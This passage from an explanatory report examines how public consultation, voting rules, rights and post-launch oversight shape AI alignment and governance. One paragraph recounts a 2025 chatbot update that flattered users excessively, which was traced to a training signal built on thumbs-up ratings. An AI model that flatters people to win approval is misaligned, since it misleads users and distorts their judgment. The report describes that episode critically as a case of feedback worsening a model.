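Bachmann and colleagues also match each stage of development to a type of vote. They recommend the median when people have to agree on a number, such as the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. If five groups propose 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the median is 10%. The group that wants 50% can't raise the median by demanding 100%, but doing so would raise the average from 19% to 29%.

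Choosing principles for a chatbot's constitution is like electing members of a committee. Suppose 60% of participants support one set of ten principles, the other 40% support a different ten, and the constitution has room for only ten. If the ten with the most votes win, the majority fills every place. The Polis score would reject all 20, since each has no support in one of the groups. A proportional rule would take six from the majority's set and four from the minority's. This seems the fairest of the three, but the six and the four may contradict each other, and the model would then have to resolve the voters' disagreement.

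The paper contains no experiments, and it does not settle who the stakeholders are or how to ask non-experts about technical choices. So far, it has mainly been used to get developers to state what they would count as a failure.

### Alternatives to a single answer

A chatbot can give different answers to different people, so it doesn't always need a single winner. Pluralistic alignment is the name for attempts to preserve a range of values in a model instead of averaging them. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out three versions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A fourth approach, fixed rights, can apply alongside any of them. Suppose a woman asks whether she should turn down a job abroad to look after her father:

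| Approach | What she would get | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Range of views | The case for going, for staying and for possible compromises | Which views are reasonable |
| Steering | Advice that fits the values she has stated | The default, and the limits of steering |
| Matching a population | One view, chosen as often as people in the population hold it | Which population |
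| Fixed rights | Any of these, as long as the answer respects certain limits | Which limits, and who may change them |

Showing the range of views suits this question well because she can decide for herself, but current models may not do this often. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts in which values conflict, stakeholders disagree or important information is missing, and gave them to four models. The models dealt with the difficulty properly in 13.7% of answers, or 27.2% if partial successes count. The researchers wrote the prompts to demonstrate a gap in testing, so these percentages are weak evidence of how models perform in everyday use.

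The main objection to showing a range of views is that someone has to decide which ones to include. A range that is too narrow hides minority opinions, and one that is too wide presents false claims, such as those about vaccines, as one side of a debate. Some people also want advice instead of a survey of opinion. The approach doesn't work for a system that has to take a single action, such as choosing which patient a doctor sees first.

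Steering leaves the choice of values to users. The system can learn their values from settings or from a few past choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that this personalization may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think, and they cite calls to limit it. Steering also ignores people who are affected but aren't users. The father has a great deal at stake in the advice, but his daughter sets the chatbot's values. Many users will probably never change the settings, so the developer still has to choose a default for them.

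A model that matches a population would advise 60% of users to go if 60% of people would say so. Ordinary training can come close to this if the model chooses between answers with the probabilities its scores imply, instead of always giving the one with the highest score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that people then fare, on average, as if the model picked a random annotator for each request and followed that person's choice. The proof assumes that the training requests resemble those in actual use and that people's preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features. But developers often train models to favor high-scoring answers more strongly than this, and minority answers can then largely disappear, which researchers call preference collapse.

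Halpern and colleagues note that variety across many conversations is valuable in creative work. In advice, it makes what a person hears depend on luck. A system that faithfully matched the range of opinion in a population would also reproduce that population's mistakes and prejudices in proportion to how common they are. In decisions about benefits or child protection, it would be indefensible to treat two identical families differently because the system had sampled a different opinion for each.

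The maximal lottery uses chance more selectively. It gives each option a probability such that no other choice would beat the lottery on average in majority comparisons. If one option beats all others, as A does in the loan example, the lottery always picks it. It mixes options only when majorities form a cycle. In the example with 23 voters, it would choose B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that a training method based on this lottery has the best possible guarantee for people's average welfare when developers see only pairwise choices. The guarantee covers the worst case, where the strength of people's preferences, which pairwise choices don't record, makes a method's choice as bad as possible. When annotators' choices reliably follow their preferences, ordinary preference training can do at least about twice as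 badly in the worst case. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that typical users would notice a difference.

### Majority rule and minority rights

Majority rule gives every participant equal weight, and it is hard to justify letting 40 people overrule 60 on a matter that affects them all equally. But the same minority can lose every vote, including votes on issues that matter far more to its members than to others. Proportional rules give the minority a share of the decisions. Fixed rights remove certain decisions from the vote. For example, requiring the chatbot to work with screen readers would protect the 50 blind participants, whatever the others preferred.

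Bao and colleagues similarly argue that if a developer adds up separate scores for helpfulness, privacy and safety during training, a high score for helpfulness can offset a serious breach of privacy. They recommend hard constraints that an answer must meet before the other scores count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out how much such protection could lower average welfare. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset and calculated how each would fare under different rules. Under both ordinary training and a rule that maximized average welfare, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. The researchers then maximized the average while guaranteeing every person a minimum level of welfare. This lowered the average, and raising the minimum lowered it further. Most of the drop came from a small number of people whose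 preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's.

Whether those few people deserve protection depends on what they want. Someone who needs plain language has a strong claim, while someone who wants the chatbot to insult foreigners has none, but the calculation treats both as people with low welfare. It also describes what people like about an answer using only 15 features, so it can miss harms those features don't capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the minimum gains power, but reply that developers already exercise the same power less visibly when they choose annotators.

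Rights can also conflict with what everyone prefers. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can work for all possible preferences, follow unanimous wishes and let at least two people each decide one private matter. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide about his own reading, the prude declines and the libertine reads it, even though both would have preferred that the prude read it.

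Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic method of training can't let more than one person build private ethical preferences into a model regardless of what others want. That is a good reason not to give every annotator a personal veto, but a weaker objection to a short list of rights that are the same for everyone. The conflict in Sen's example arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads, and an organizer can ignore such preferences when the matter is private. In a consultation on whether a chatbot may discuss contraception with adults, for example, the organizer could ignore people who only want to stop others from asking.

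Someone still has to write the list of rights, and a company that writes it alone replaces the majority's judgment with its own. Many countries address this problem by letting the public adopt a constitution, requiring more than a simple majority to change it, and leaving courts to apply it. A developer could similarly ask a deliberative forum to propose the rights before any vote on ordinary rules, make them harder to amend than the rest of the specification, and let an outside body hear complaints from people who think the model has violated their rights.

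## Checking whether the consultation changed anything, and continuing it after launch

Even after an organizer combines people's answers into a decision, that decision can fail to reach the system. An engineer may drop a rule that slows the model down, or an update six months later may undo the decision. Participants rarely see either happen, so the organizer needs a record that an outsider can check.

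### Following one comment to a change in the system

Mushkani's minimum documentation (the stage, the groups, the decisions open to them and the mechanism) is a good starting point. Mushkani's atlas of projects treats a claim of participation without these details as "documentation-insufficient". But an organizer could document all four and then ignore everyone, because they describe the arrangements and not what came of them. To show results, the organizer needs an entry for each piece of input. For the hospital that wants a model to score how urgently patients need a doctor, an invented entry might look like this:

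| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| The input, in the person's own words | "My mother couldn't explain the pain in English, so they made her wait" |
| The decision it concerns | Which data the model uses |
| Who decided | The head of the emergency department and a delegate of the patients' association |
| What they adopted or refused, and why | Adopted: the model no longer uses the length of the nurse's notes, which are short when nobody interprets. Refused: an interpreter for every arrival, because of the cost |
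| Whether participants confirmed the reading | The daughter agreed with the change but objected to the refusal |
| Whether measured behavior changed | In 400 past visits by patients who needed an interpreter, the old model scored 72 too low and the new one 44 |

The last row compares both models on the same visits. Suppose the new model corrected 40 of the 72 mistakes and made 12 new ones. If the change had no real effect, corrections and new mistakes would be about equally common, and a split as uneven as 40 to 12 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The hospital should run the same comparison for its other patients, since a fix for one group can worsen the scores for another.

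In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes the Participation Ledger, a standard digital format for such records. The ledger links each contribution to the change it led to, and each change to a test that developers can repeat on later versions. Contributors can earn credits when a test they suggested catches a fault, and an organization may convert these credits into pay. Mushkani compared the idea with the public documents of four urban AI projects. Three projects partly explained how contributions had led to changes, and the fourth did not explain it. Only one of the four stated how it paid people. These projects describe their participatory methods in some detail, so ordinary consultations probably leave even less to check.

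Nobody has yet run the ledger in a live public service. Its links record only what the developers say they changed in response to a comment, so the repeatable tests matter more. A permanent log is also a problem for people who later want to withdraw. Mushkani suggests storing references to contributions in the log where possible, instead of the contributions themselves, so that an organizer could delete the original.

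An organizer that keeps such records should avoid summarizing them in a single adoption rate. If 80 people ask for clearer wording and 20 ask the agency to stop scoring families, the agency can accept the first request, refuse the second and truthfully report that it adopted 80% of the input. Separate figures for each decision, with the reasons for refusals, would make the second group's refusal visible.

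### Objections that the records leave out

The entries are also only as good as the headings staff file them under. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about public AI systems in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They argue that there is a "legibility trap", in which agencies keep input that fits their forms, such as attendance figures and comments on features, and lose objections that would limit the agencies' power.

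Allegheny County's FAQ lists six meetings about its child-protection tool, including three early ones for "key external stakeholders". According to Pandey and Saxena, the county's process evaluation names professionals and organizations such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. They found no document showing that families with data in the tool took part. Parents may still have attended, but the county would have had good reason to mention consulting them. The evaluation describes people asking whether the tool would collect new data about families. The official documents don't show that the county considered and rejected the more basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

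The Detroit case is less convincing as an example of filtering. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that Detroit was using facial recognition against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. A councilmember replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the city renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference among others. Their source for the debate is a radio station's report, which may have left out fuller answers. An elected council that hears an objection and votes against it also differs from a county that never records the objection. Still, the council owed Petty a reply to her comparison with white cities.

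An organizer can guard against both failures by adding a heading for objections to the project itself. Staff should quote these objections in full, and whoever has the power to cancel the project should answer them in writing.

### Participation-washing and the replies to it

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that machine learning was heading toward participation-washing, in which organizations take credit for involving people without giving them influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, each of which can fail differently.

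People often do unpaid work for AI systems without knowing it. For example, millions of people who typed in house numbers to prove they were human helped Google read its street photographs. Sloane and colleagues want designers to recognize such contributions as work. Birhane and colleagues think that people participate only if they know they are doing so, so these contributions would not count as participation.

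Consultation goes wrong when an organizer uses it to justify a decision already made. The organizer can then cite the people who attended as support for the system, even if they opposed it. Sloane and colleagues recommend tying each consultation to a specific context, which makes it harder to cite a general discussion of AI as support for a particular product. They also argue that participation as justice has to be genuine and long-term. A single workshop doesn't meet that standard because it ends before anyone knows what the organizer will do.

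The critique is right about many projects, but it can lead people to dismiss modest consultations that worked, as the one in Arnstein's Denver example did. In 2025 the UK Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that more than 1,000 students gave their views over six weeks, with many stressing the relationship between students and teachers. He says the discussions led to changes in government standards for AI in schools. Davies works for Connected by Data, a campaign group that worked on the project, and his summary doesn't include the old and new wording, which anyone verifying the claim would need to see.

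Refusing a limited consultation also has a drawback, because the developers will usually build the system anyway and will know less about the people it affects. Refusal makes most sense when it can stop a project, as the parents' campaign in St. Paul did. Where it can't, people can set conditions for taking part, such as pay, the right to publish a dissent and a deadline for the organizer's response.

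Birhane and colleagues note that many benefits of participation, such as new skills, stronger community ties and a sense of power, are gradual and hard to measure, which complicates attempts to settle the dispute with data. A consultation that changed nothing in the model may still have helped a group organize. This is a good reason to ask participants what they gained, but such gains don't support a company's claim that participants influenced the model.

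To test a claim of influence, an outsider needs to know what the organizer would have done without the consultation. The organizer can write down its plan beforehand and give it to someone independent. A change from the plan is then evidence of influence, especially if it cost the organizer money or delayed the launch. An organizer could cheat by submitting a deliberately bad plan and letting participants "correct" it, so the independent person should also see the budget and any contracts already signed.

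A consultation may be sincere even if nothing changes, because participants may have agreed with the plan. Evidence of sincerity must then come from what the organizer had committed to do if they disagreed. An agency that had promised to cancel a purchase after a negative vote took a real risk, unlike one that had already paid the supplier.

### Whether a company can make its own decisions legitimate

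Influence on a decision does not by itself make the decision legitimate, since the people with influence may be the wrong ones. Political scientists who study the European Union have a useful way of breaking legitimacy down. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on whether decisions reflect what the people concerned want, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the decisions work for them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, accountable and fair. Applied to a consultation, these become questions about who took part, how the process ran and what resulted:

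| | OpenAI's 2025 study | Anthropic's 2026 dialogues | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Scholars, clergy and others whom the company invited | Elders who decided to start the work, then about 2,500 speakers |
| How the process ran | People ranked answers; staff chose the amendments and did not show participants the final proposals | Private meetings, many under nondisclosure agreements | A broadcaster that belongs to five tribes guards the recordings, and speakers keep ownership |
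| What resulted | Changes to the Model Spec, which the release notes do not list one by one | An ethical reminder for Claude that reduced misaligned behavior in internal tests, without published figures | Māori speech tools, and a license that forbids uses such as surveillance |
| What it can justify | A claim that OpenAI looked for evidence of public opinion | A claim that Anthropic took expert advice | Te Hiku's authority over the recordings, most clearly for the five tribes |

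Te Hiku does best because a community that existed before the project can hold it to account, although speakers from other tribes can't replace it. OpenAI reached a wider range of people than Anthropic, but Anthropic can point to a measured change in a model's behavior. Neither company gave participants any control over the outcome.

People may accept a company's decision after a consultation even if they have no good reason to. In research on courts and the police, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. A company can therefore increase acceptance by running a procedure that merely looks fair. A survey showing that users trust the result would not establish that their trust is justified.

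A company hardly needs a public mandate to decide how many emojis its chatbot uses, because users who dislike the result can switch to another product. A good consultation can strengthen such a decision by giving users evidence that the company considered their interests. Consultation does much less to justify a decision that affects people who can't leave, such as a rule about political persuasion that could influence an election. The company selects the participants, writes the questions and keeps the right to ignore the answers, so the consultation can't give it authority over outsiders that it lacked before. Birhane and colleagues conclude that participation organized by private actors can't replace democratic politics. They argue that on matters of major public concern, citizens have rights and decision-makers must answer to them.

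Legislatures have left many of these questions open, so a company has to choose some rule in the meantime, and consulting people is better than not consulting them. But this justifies only a provisional rule that the company will give up when a lawful authority decides otherwise. A company can also hand over some of its power. Meta has bound itself to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, although the board's recommendations on general policy are only advisory. The legitimacy of that arrangement comes from the limits on the company and lasts only as long as the company can't easily remove them.

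In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes moving the largest decisions from companies to a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Companies would no longer judge their own case, but the assembly would have to persuade or compel them to obey it, and its independence from governments would make compulsion harder.

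### Why influence ends at launch

Even participants who had real influence on a system's design usually lose it when the system goes live. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion piece on the OECD's website, describes this pattern from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, where control went back to whoever built or commissioned the system once the design phase ended. The piece argues that this happens because methods for involving people in design have improved a great deal, while institutions through which they can exercise authority afterwards hardly exist.

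Money and contracts make the problem worse. A grant pays for workshops but often ends at launch, while the supplier's contract continues and allows updates to the model. New data, new versions and new uses require decisions that nobody discussed in the workshops. An agency might promise parents that a score will only be used to offer them childcare, and two years later a new manager might use it to select families for investigation.

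The OECD piece was written by a member of a New York University team that is trying to build the missing institutions. In Malawi, the team and local partners are creating a system for reporting crises by voice, and they intend community councils to oversee its data practices, model updates and deployment. In the Philippines, the team is working with Kalinga State University on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative, in which communities control how their traditional knowledge is digitized and used. The projects draw on Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning work showing that communities can manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. Under this model, a community keeps authority over its data instead of handing it to a trustee.

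The author calls both projects early-stage experiments. Council meetings in Malawi require travel, translation and pay for participants, and these costs exceed typical budgets for AI development, although the piece gives no amounts. The councils are also slow, which is a serious drawback in a system for emergencies because operators can't wait for a meeting before they fix a fault during a flood. The councils could agree in advance which decisions operators may make alone, and review those decisions within a fixed time. The author also concedes that gender, age and ethnicity affect whose voice counts in a community, and that a system would have failed if it worked brilliantly for two years and then collapsed because the money for governance ran out.

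Oakland, California, requires public review by law. Its Privacy Advisory Commission dates from 2016, after residents had campaigned against a surveillance center at the port. As Pandey and Saxena explain, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation before it approves any surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. They note that Oakland's rules are worded to make engagement a condition the council has to meet, whereas Allegheny County's documents describe it as something the county does and reports.

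The law has not been enough on its own. The commission has nine volunteer members and had no full-time staff to collect information from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the law by withholding documents the commission had requested. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021, after years of protest, with an exception for "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would define these circumstances themselves and that the council would approve the exceptions in closed session. A community body therefore needs staff and a legal right to documents, and someone other than the agency has to decide what counts as an emergency.

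An agency without such a law can still write some protection into its contracts. Mushkani's ledger includes "capability vouchers", which let an authorized community representative ask for a function to be paused or allow it only on certain conditions. If a model update fails a test based on residents' complaints, the representative could suspend the function until the supplier repairs it. This works only if the agency controls the system and the contract requires it. A simpler safeguard is an expiry date, after which the agency must switch the system off unless the community body agrees to renew it. Without an expiry date, the agency can keep a harmful system running by doing nothing, and people who want to stop it have to mobilize against it.

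### Whether complaints lead to changes

Most people will never sit on a council, and their usual way to influence a system after launch is to report a problem. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. When the others offered a list of problems to choose from, the list always covered answer quality but only sometimes covered bias, harm or offensive content.

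The researchers also tested their own feedback form with 13 eBay customers. Some who had to report something serious took the familiar thumbs-down button for a simple vote and looked for another way to report it. Some doubted that anyone at the company would read their comments or fix the problem. The study, which eBay helped to carry out, tested how easy the forms are to use, not what companies do with the answers. All these buttons are inside the product, so people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it can't press them.

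Feedback can change a model for the worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. As Frik and colleagues recount, the company later identified a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the causes. The ratings recorded whether people liked an answer when they read it, and many people like flattery. In their complaints, users judged how the chatbot should behave, which is what a consultation tries to find out.

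Individual complaints are easy to dismiss as exceptions, so Dai wants to combine reports from the public into evaluations, arguing that aggregated information is more likely to influence people with power. An organization could help by numbering each report, publishing how many it received on each problem, and stating what it changed.

Affected people can also gather the evidence themselves. In 2020, workers for the American delivery company Shipt suspected that a new algorithm had cut their pay. They sent screenshots of their pay records to a tool that a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built with them. The pooled records showed that many were earning less than before, which no worker could have established alone. But the company had no duty to respond to the findings, which is the usual weakness of outside audits.

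Publicity can make up for some of this weakness. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested software for classifying faces by gender that had done badly in an earlier public audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35% to 17% at IBM and from 21% to under 2% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. This is good evidence that naming companies led them to act. However, researchers led the audit, and the fault was easy to measure, whereas a company can't resolve a complaint that a system should not exist by lowering an error rate.

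A more orderly alternative is to use professional assessors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for outside experts to examine a system throughout its life, with interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities and a rubric for rating each stage. The researchers have tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a private firm's tool for tagging documents. Because the assessors bring the rubric, communities can supply evidence but don't decide what counts as a failure. An agency could let tenants add their own criteria before the assessment starts.

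An appeal can correct a decision about one person if that person knows a system was involved and can reach someone with the power to overrule it. But few people appeal. The health research organization KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers in the United States denied in 2023, and that about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover decisions made with and without AI, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case. Even so, many of the denials that nobody appealed were probably wrong too. An organization that loses an appeal should therefore look for everyone else affected by the same mistake, and correct the system as well as the individual decision.

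Sometimes the only adequate remedy is to withdraw the system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, which combined official records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union federation had brought the case, and the court found that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. The plaintiffs succeeded because they could go to a court that the government did not control but had to obey.

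### The campaign for a citizens' track

No court or council has comparable authority over AI systems that operate across borders. A campaign that began in 2026 aims to give the public a permanent place in international discussions of how to govern them. More than 50 people attended its first meeting in March, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The campaign proposes a "citizens' track" to connect local assemblies and global public deliberation to bodies such as the United Nations.

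The campaign published a white paper on July 6, 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies summarizes its main request, that international forums create "docking points" where they hear and respond to the results of public deliberation. These could include a chance to influence the agenda beforehand and time on the program. The white paper also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the organizations that connect them to global meetings. In the campaign's submission to the UN, Davies adds that a permanent mechanism should track how public input shaped the discussions and report back to those who gave it.

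The campaign's supporters have collected examples to show that the idea is practical. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a case book of more than 80 public processes about AI over the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Davies also cites a global assembly linked to the COP30 climate conference, in which 100 people chosen by lottery spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject before making recommendations. These examples show that such events are possible, including across languages, but not how often a government or company changed a decision as a result.

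The Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists cooperation with many kinds of stakeholders among the recurring themes but does not mention a citizens' track. Participants at a civil society gathering held alongside the meeting discussed what including affected communities requires "beyond symbolic participation", according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In September the campaign, whose website is Citizens' Track on AI, held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

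The UN Dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't order a company to change a model, so a citizens' track would give people only indirect influence over companies. It could still matter if governments later turn the discussions into law, or if the same recommendation from assemblies on several continents makes it harder for governments to claim that the public doesn't care. The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York in May 2027. If the UN adopts the tracking that Davies proposes, participants will be able to see what the delegates did with their recommendations, but they would need developers to keep similar records to see what developers did with them.
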